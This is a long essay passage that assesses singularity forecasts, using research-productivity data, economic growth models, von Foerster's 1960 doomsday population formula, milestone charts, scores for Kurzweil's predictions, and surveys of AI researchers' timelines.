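Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested the first assumption on Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

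The 18-fold figure depends on which research spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide definition gives a factor of 8 and the broadest a factor of 26. Bloom and colleagues also warn that any research spending missing from the early years would exaggerate the rise, although they took care to include companies that have since disappeared.

Any of these figures contradicts Solomonoff's second equation. An 18-fold larger community should have cut his four-year halving time to under three months. The same data are a problem for Kurzweil's first double exponential, where the growth rate rises in proportion to resources. Research spending is not quite the same as his N, but it grew roughly exponentially, as he assumed. Yet the growth rate of transistor counts did not rise, and the extra effort was needed just to keep it steady.

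Bloom and colleagues describe this with the formula

growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S

where A is the technology level, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For Moore's law they estimate β = 0.2, by dividing the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% yearly growth. Even this modest value has large effects over time. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the formula implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold.

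The same estimate can also support an explosion, even though it looks like strong evidence against one. If AI does all the research and the budget for computers is fixed, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, this makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), where λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With no duplication and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.8, well above the threshold of 1. Starting from a doubling every two years, the singularity would arrive after 3.6 years instead of 2.9. With λ = 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues use as a check, the exponent is about 1.6 and the singularity would arrive after 4.8 years.

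Diminishing returns as weak as those in chip research would therefore hardly delay an explosion, but strong enough ones would prevent it. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β = 3.4, which makes the exponent −1.4, so growth would slow down even if AI did all the research. β is even higher for corn yields. AI research has its own β, and we can't infer it from the value for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI researchers have used up some of their easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

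### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

A step that takes the same time however fast the researchers work changes Yudkowsky's sum much more than mild diminishing returns do. The table again starts with a two-year doubling, but now a fixed amount of time in each doubling goes to building, testing or waiting, and only the remaining time shrinks as the researchers speed up.

| Gain in computing power | No feedback | Everything speeds up | 0.2 years fixed | 1 year fixed |
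|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 20 years | 4 years | 5.6 years | 12 years |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 40 years | 4 years | 7.6 years | 22 years |
| Billionfold (30 doublings) | 60 years | 4 years | 9.6 years | 32 years |

If each doubling includes a step that takes a fixed time, however short, the model no longer produces a singularity. Growth accelerates at first, then settles into an ordinary exponential whose doubling time equals the length of that step. For hardware, the step may be long, because only part of the one to two years that Kryder allowed for each improvement is spent thinking. Even with a full year of unavoidable delay per doubling, a billionfold gain would take roughly half as long as it would without the acceleration.

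Because software can be improved without building new factories, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computers stays roughly constant. But researchers still have to test their ideas, and AI experiments use a great deal of computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the deciding question is how easily research labor and computing power for experiments can replace each other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, experiments become a bottleneck, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers can raise research output only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require returns so strong that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without any AI, which is hard to believe given the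 chip data. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce experiments, and an explosion based on software alone is possible.

Tasks that only people can do would also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better AI: a fixed stock of computers can run more AI researchers, and those researchers can take over more of the tasks that still need people. In its model, the weaker effect eventually determines the rate of progress, and an explosion happens only if that effect is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Even with a million copies of a system that can do 95% of a project, the project would have to wait for people to do the other 5%.

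AI could also shorten the physical steps. It already helps design chips, and robots might one day do more of the manufacturing. That would reduce the fixed time in the table, but not necessarily to zero.

### Evidence from AI research itself

The feedback loop already exists in a weak form. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and, in 2026, ran experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Measurements of how much such systems sped up the research are harder to find.

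In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had made an important piece of the software for training its Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training as a whole by about 1%, because that piece accounted for only a small part of the total time. The result is self-improvement, since Gemini models helped to speed up their own training, but a 1% gain is far smaller than the doublings in Solomonoff's or Yudkowsky's models.

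In a randomized trial that the evaluation group METR published in July 2025, AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Their misjudgment is a good reason to distrust estimates based on what researchers say about their own productivity. The measured slowdown is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research now, because the trial used the tools of early 2025 and the programmers were not doing AI research.

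Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as computer programs. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

In the models in this section, an explosion requires the speedup to keep growing as the AI improves. If AI makes research twice as fast and the factor then stays at two, progress follows the same curve in half the time. So a single measured speedup, however large, would not settle whether an explosion is coming. A better test would compare successive generations of AI on the same kind of research to see whether each one shortens the work by more than the last, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

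### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

If computers were starting to replace people throughout the economy, the national accounts should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2017) looked for this in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The outcome in his model again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between information technology and other inputs to production, such as labor, energy and materials. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering, because computing cannot replace essentials such as food. If it is above 1, businesses use ever more computing in place of labor, and growth accelerates without limit.

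Even then, the acceleration can take a long time to appear. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and information technology improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages still rise faster and faster because total income grows faster than labor's share shrinks.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and proposed six tests for whether one is approaching. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adapts three of them and adds other indicators. The table compares his results with the lab's readings of 1 July 2026.

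| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus (2017) | Stanford (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
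| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

The two dates in the table are extrapolations. Since 2000, capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which at this pace would happen around 2100. But he extended the trend as a straight line, while in his model the share rises as part of an accelerating process, so if the model is right, the straight line gives too late a date.

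Of the Stanford lab's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four show mild evidence of a transformation and two show strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence. The two strong readings are less impressive than they sound, because the lab compares recent data with the 2010 level and so deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. It describes both indicators as continuing their historical upward trend. Output, productivity and energy use, which should change most in an explosion, are all neutral. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because it expects the ratio to fall eventually, as each machine produces more. If the lab is right, Nordhaus's negative result on that test is not evidence against a singularity.

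In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted Nordhaus's tests as some evidence against an early singularity. The discussion also includes the objection that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

A more basic objection is that Nordhaus tested a different mechanism. He examines computers replacing other inputs in production, whereas Solomonoff and Yudkowsky expected computers to replace researchers. Nordhaus mentions models of that kind but sets them aside, because productivity had not accelerated and the models lacked diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review both mechanisms and find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating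 research as well would make growth accelerate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed twelve arguments about whether AI will make growth about ten times faster by the end of this century and gave it even odds.

Research employs a small part of the workforce, so AI could take over much of this work before capital's share of national income changed noticeably. National accounts can show that an economic explosion has not started, but they would give little warning of one that begins inside a few AI companies.

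## Singularity dates from population, economic output and historical milestones

Some forecasters reach dates close to Kurzweil's without any data on computers, by fitting a curve to world population, world economic output, or a list of turning points in history. These series cover two thousand years or more, so they should distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth better than a few decades of chip data can. The oldest of these forecasts was for 13 November 2026.

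### The population formula of 1960

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual model from biology, in which crowding slows a population's growth until it levels off along a logistic curve. They suspected that people are different because people can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger and disease, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote this as

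dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

which becomes infinite in the year t₀. With k = 1 this is the simple hyperbola, and the equation is the a = 2 case of the one Kurzweil later examined and rejected.

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ. The best fit was K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years on the date. The estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve. Under this formula, the population would double in about 33 years from 1960 and in about five years from 2016. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

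Von Foerster and his students also estimated how well earlier rulers could have done with the same formula. Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This makes the method look steadily more reliable, but it hands each ruler the right formula in advance, and choosing the formula is the hard part. The curve also fails when extended backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe. (The paper points this out with some relish.)

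### How long the formula worked

The table compares the formula with the years in which world population reached each billion.

| Year | World population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 2011 | 7 billion | 11.6 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion |

For more than three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says it began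 to fall behind in 1993. According to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the equation outperformed most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s.

That is a very good record for a formula with three constants, but it overstates the formula's accuracy. The population was already 8% above the curve in 1960 and about 14% above it by 1974. From 1974 to 1987 the population rose by 25% while the formula's value rose by 32%, so the gap narrowed. The population's growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and fell below the formula's rising rate later in that decade. Anyone who checked only the total population would have noticed the change almost twenty years late.

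The formula fails because people in richer and healthier countries had fewer children. Von Foerster and his students had assumed that cooperation would make people better off and that better-off populations would grow faster. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

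Even without that change, biological limits would have kept population from following the curve all the way to 2026. By 2002 the formula required the world population to grow by 4% a year, roughly Kenya's rate around 1980 and one of the fastest rates of natural increase any country has sustained. It would eventually have required the population to double in six months, which is impossible because a pregnancy takes nine.

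### Did the authors mean it?

According to Cohen, the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 covers 12 to 16 November 2026, so either the match was a coincidence or the value was adjusted to produce it. Any such adjustment would be negligible compared with the estimate's error of five and a half years.

It is harder to tell whether the forecast as a whole was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers and found no admission that it was. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, defended the article vigorously in the letters pages of *Science*, and never wrote about population again. He took one deadpan letter seriously and drafted a withering reply, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned just before publication that the letter was a joke. MacEachern doubts that the authors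 believed humanity would end on the predicted day.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, gives the best evidence of what von Foerster's paper was for, because the two men discussed it. Rocha says it was a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper's text supports this. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which at the time meant halving the birth rate. Rocha also thinks von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The paper gives less support for this, since it relies on past data throughout and expects an escape only from deliberate control.

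The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, without a world authority having to impose the decline. The population still grows by a little under 1% a year, largely because death rates have also fallen.

DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, calls the formula "dead wrong" as a forecast for 2026. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and many governments worry about too few births. Rocha reads the formula as a warning about what would happen if nothing changed. If that reading excuses the failure in 2026, it also removes most of the credit for the formula's accuracy in earlier decades, including its match in 1987.

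### Refitting the hyperbola

In their 1975 paper *The Dynamics of Long-Term Growth*, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée extended the argument from population to technology, claiming that technical progress had also followed a hyperbola over the long run. Nagy's team later tested this idea on information technology. The two kinds of growth may well be connected, because more people produce more inventions and inventions can feed more people. If so, the two hyperbolas are not fully independent evidence.

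Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used forty more years of population data and added estimates of world output and several stock indexes, including a Dow Jones series reconstructed back to 1790. They report that the population and economic data give the same singularity date, 2052, give or take ten years.

Their simpler fits show that the data constrain that date only loosely. When they fitted a plain power law without fixing the year, the result was 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index of American shares. When they fixed the year for population at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the later years fitted recent data better and ancient data worse. They describe direct fitting as "highly degenerate", meaning that many quite different solutions fit almost equally well.

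To narrow the range, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves around the main curve that get shorter as the singular date approaches. Their reasons are physical, since similar waves appear in models of cracking materials and of black holes. But they also say that an extra adjustable parameter always improves the fit, and the waves need several. The dates from all three of their simple fits fall outside the range of 2042 to 2062, so a margin of ten years understates how much the date depends on the choice of formula.

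The agreement between the population and economic dates is also weaker than it looks. Johansen and Sornette fitted the number of people but the logarithm of output and share prices, so the shared date comes from two different kinds of curve. The output series came from the economist Bradford DeLong, whose figures for early centuries are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. The stock indexes include inflation. Johansen and Sornette say that removing an average of 4% a year leaves the overall pattern intact, but they don't trust the resulting numbers.

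They knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, some 80 years before their date. They treat the peak as a rounding-off of the singularity, small compared with two thousand years of acceleration, and conclude that the world has probably already entered the transition to a new regime. It is hard to think of a result that would count against this reading, because continued acceleration would fit the predicted singularity and slower growth could be taken as the start of the transition.

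Such fits keep giving dates a few decades ahead because the growth rate of a simple hyperbola equals one divided by the years remaining, so a quantity growing at 2% a year is 50 years from its singularity. Population was growing at about that rate when von Foerster and his students were writing. When growth slows, the date moves later, and at the present rate of a little under 1% it is more than a century away. Refitting has already moved the date from 2027, using data to 1958, to 2052 or 2078, using data to 1998.

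### World output as a random process

A fitted curve gives a single date and little information about how uncertain that date is. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2020, David Roodman tries to account for this uncertainty by treating economic history as a random process, which produces a range of possible futures. In his model, the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks have lasting effects, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs.

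The model, fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, implies that an eventual explosion in output is almost certain. The median date is 2047, give or take roughly 16 years. That is only two years after Kurzweil's 2045, although the two forecasts share no data and refer to different events.

Recent growth is a problem for this forecast. Even the simple hyperbola that ends in 2047 implies growth of nearly 5% a year in 2026 and 10% in 2037. The world economy actually grows by about 3% a year, more slowly than in the 1960s. In a random model, a few slow decades can be due to chance. But population growth also fell below its hyperbola, for reasons other than chance, about two decades before the slowdown was visible in total population.

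Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. The argument for this is reasonable. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and ideas raised output. This feedback stopped when people no longer turned extra income into extra children. If machines can do research, output can buy researchers directly, as in Solomonoff's equations, and the feedback resumes. The failure of the population forecast therefore doesn't refute the output forecast. However, the argument depends entirely on what AI can do, which we can't infer from twelve thousand years of economic data.

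### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had disputed Yudkowsky's four-year sum, describes much the same history with exponential curves instead of a hyperbola. His 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* divides two million years of world output into three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began.

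On a chart of the whole period, three exponentials joined at two bends look a lot like a hyperbola. But the slower growth since the 1960s is evidence against a hyperbola, while steady growth of about 3% a year is what Hanson's account predicts between transitions.

His account gives a rough idea of when the next transition might come, but not a date when output becomes infinite. A factor of a few hundred is about eight doublings. If an industrial economy doubles every 15 years, eight doublings take 120 years, so the industrial mode would end sometime this century. If the next mode were again a hundred times as fast, output would double in about two months.

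Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" this, and two past transitions could hardly support a stronger claim. Also, nothing in the growth of a farming economy would have revealed when industry was coming or how fast it would grow. Hanson's account applies the piecewise exponential from the tests on information technology to all of human history, and it has the same weakness as a forecasting tool.

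### Charts of milestones

The last kind of evidence is the timing of major events rather than the growth of a quantity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted turning points from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, so the gaps between major events appear to be shrinking toward zero.

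Some of Kurzweil's data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who disagrees with Kurzweil's interpretation of them. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints the list of 28 milestones, distilled from thirteen sources. It starts with the Big Bang and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Most entries are clusters of events with an averaged date, so some dates are odd. The list puts the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs about ten million years too late, and agriculture at 19,200 years ago, well before most archaeologists would put it.

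Such errors hardly show on a logarithmic chart. The choice of events matters much more. On average, each of Modis's milestones is a little over twice as close to the year 2000 as the one before it. Any list with that spacing produces a nearly straight line on Kurzweil's chart, because each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before the list was made. People tend to write lists this way because they know recent history in detail and divide it finely, while giving a billion years of microbes a single entry. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line converging on 1500, since the printing press, the fall of Constantinople and the voyage of Columbus all fell within a lifetime.

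Kurzweil used fifteen lists of milestones, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, so the pattern doesn't depend on one person's choices. Combining lists can't remove the bias that all the compilers share from looking back from about the same date. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since population and economic output also sped up, and nobody chose those figures for being dramatic. But the charts can't show how much of the crowding of milestones near the present is real and how much comes from the way compilers chose events.

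### One list, two curves

Modis turns the list into numbers by defining a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is one divided by the gap that follows it. His curves therefore show the gaps between milestones, plotted against milestone number instead of calendar year.

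An exponential and a logistic curve fit these values about equally well. They disagree completely about what comes next.

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Because the exponential is a function of milestone number rather than years, it behaves like a hyperbola when plotted against time. Each gap is a little under half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's sum, and an unlimited number of milestones should have occurred by the end of 2021, which did not happen. Modis says only that five milestones were due and none has appeared, since nothing in the past 25 years compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

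This is a fair refutation of the exponential, but it gives little support to the logistic, because the two fits clearly differ only at the last point. The gaps at the end of the list are 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Continuing the exponential backwards from the table gives a final gap of about 29 years, so the only evidence for a slowdown is the difference between 45 years and 29. Modis's final gap runs from 1950 to 1995. The 1950 date stands for a cluster that includes Sputnik, launched in 1957, and the 1995 date stands for one that includes the internet, whose World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. The gap between those two events is 34 years, and using it removes most of the slowdown.

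The logistic also assumes that the future mirrors the past. Its midpoint falls almost exactly on the 28th milestone, so the forecast gaps lengthen much as the earlier ones shortened, and change becomes steadily rarer for centuries. Modis supports this with an argument from physics. Cream stirred into coffee starts as a simple mixture, becomes complicated as it swirls, and is simple again once blended. He expects the complexity of the world to rise and fall in the same way. That may well hold for the universe as a whole, but the coffee cup is a closed system, and Modis accepts that the world his milestones describe is an open one. The eventual fate of the universe also gives no way to determine whether the peak fell in 1990 or lies a million years ahead.

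### Who decides what counts

Modis compiled the list, made the forecast and then judged that no milestone had occurred. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or CRISPR gene editing, which biologists introduced in 2012.

The AI advances of 2025 and 2026 make this problem more pressing. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and finish programming work that would take a skilled person days. Modis had earlier suggested that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together make up the milestone due around 2033. If historians date such a milestone to 2025, the gap since the 1995 milestone will be 30 years, compared with the 38 predicted by the logistic curve and the 14 predicted by the exponential.

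A different historian could split the same events into separate milestones. Neural networks broke through in image recognition in 2012, chatbots reached the general public in 2022, and AI produced major mathematical proofs in 2026. These leave gaps of 17, 10 and 4 years, so the milestones would again crowd together and imply a new singularity in the near future.

Counting fourteen years of progress in one technology as one milestone rather than three seems more consistent with the rest of the list, because Modis put the transistor, the structure of DNA, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik into a single entry. But he also gave the first flowering plants their own entry, and neither he nor Kurzweil stated a rule for merging and splitting events that someone else could apply without knowing which curve the result would support.

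## How past forecasts fared, and what forecasters extrapolate now

Scoring an old forecast, like compiling a list of milestones, requires someone to judge which events count. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009. He says 86% of them came true or nearly did, while one group of volunteers put the figure at 42% and another at 30%.

### Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores

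In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 147 of his own predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He first scored ten predictions chosen at random and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions on a five-point scale. Nine people responded, and 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true, while 46% were false or weakly false. Volunteers from the website Youtopia were harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. The remaining ratings in both groups were "cannot decide".

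Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap. He made his predictions by decade, so he counts those that came true a few years late as essentially correct, but only 12 predictions, or 8%, fall into this group. How people read the wording makes a bigger difference. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counts music players clipped to a blouse as meeting that description. He also counts his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard as correct, because cameras and MP3 players contain computers. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the predictions this way. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* likewise found his predictions hard to score.

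The total also depends on how a scorer divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the failed prediction counted as half right. A stricter reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, thought 10 to 20% was fairer than the 50% Armstrong had found in his sample of ten.

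Percentages like these are hard to compare between forecasters because some predictions are harder to get right than others. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, mainly for betting against people who had made bad bets. Kurzweil's predictions were much bolder, and Armstrong considers even 30% far better than chance. Armstrong calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

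Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. When 34 volunteers scored 105 of his 1999 statements about 2019, about 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 65% were false or weakly false. The five statements that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality and lifelike remote communication. One of the most accurate statements was that near-unbreakable encryption would spread while privacy remained a political issue.

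Kurzweil's errors were uneven, which makes a single correction to his later dates unreliable. One commenter on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software, which matters most for his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. That date would move to 2039 if all his predictions ran ten years late, and to 2059 if everything took twice as long as he expected in 1999.

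### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at AI forecasters in general, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and labeled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

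The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by non-experts. The 15 failed predictions, whose dates had already passed, showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no visible benefit, though they call the evidence that forecasters favor this range weak. The sample of failed predictions is also small, and it leaves out forecasts whose dates had not yet arrived.

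One analysis found no support for the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions with an estimate of the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to be poor because forecasters almost never learn whether they were right. They also distinguish progress through "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind can be forecast fairly well, and Moore's law is their best example. People who forecast that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's power assume that only grind is still needed, usually without arguing for it.

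Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30%. If computing power can produce insights, the distinction between insight and laborious work becomes less clear, which helps the case for extrapolating from computing trends. But forecasters still can't tell from this how much computing the next insight will need.

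### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers for which a detailed set of forecast dates has been published. In October 2023, it drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, or 15% of those invited, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. To avoid hearing only from people with strong views, the team didn't mention risk in the invitation and paid respondents.

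Most respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
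|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next year, during which ChatGPT launched. The questions stayed nearly the same and the change was statistically significant, so researchers' expectations had shifted.

The forecast dates are much less reliable than the shift in them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the forecasts for these two milestones are 69 years apart. The answers also depend on the question's format. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must fit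 a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment.

Ten years before the 2023 survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a different group of experts different questions and got a similar date. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The expected date barely moved between the two surveys, so the wait shortened by about ten years. This is how a forecast should behave if nothing surprising happens, and it does not fit the idea that AI is always twenty years away.

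The latest forecasts from a large panel are no earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions. With the 20% chance of no AGI this century included, the experts' forecast reaches even odds in about 2057.

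Forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress on questions that could be checked quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

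Another group did better over one year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters for 2025 were about right on test scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly the kind of junior AI professionals common in the AI safety community. Their accuracy is a reason to take their judgment of trends seriously. But a date for human-level AI also depends on where on those trends the threshold lies, and forecasters can't check that with one year of test scores.

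### What has replaced Moore's law

Few people now use the number of transistors on a chip to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The closest replacement is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Sevilla and Roldán, of the research group Epoch AI, found in 2024 that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which means it doubled every five or six months.

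Training compute is a total, like the number of internet hosts, and much of its growth came from higher spending. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That rise accounts for more than half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. At that pace, if the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2026, its equivalent in 2034 would cost over $1 trillion. Growth has to slow eventually, as it did in the chip revenue trend that Moore plotted, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

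Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware charts left out gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. Multiplying this gain by the growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about 13-fold a year on the central estimates and 7- to 26-fold across the ranges. At 13-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes under three years, compared with twenty years at Moore's two-year doubling.

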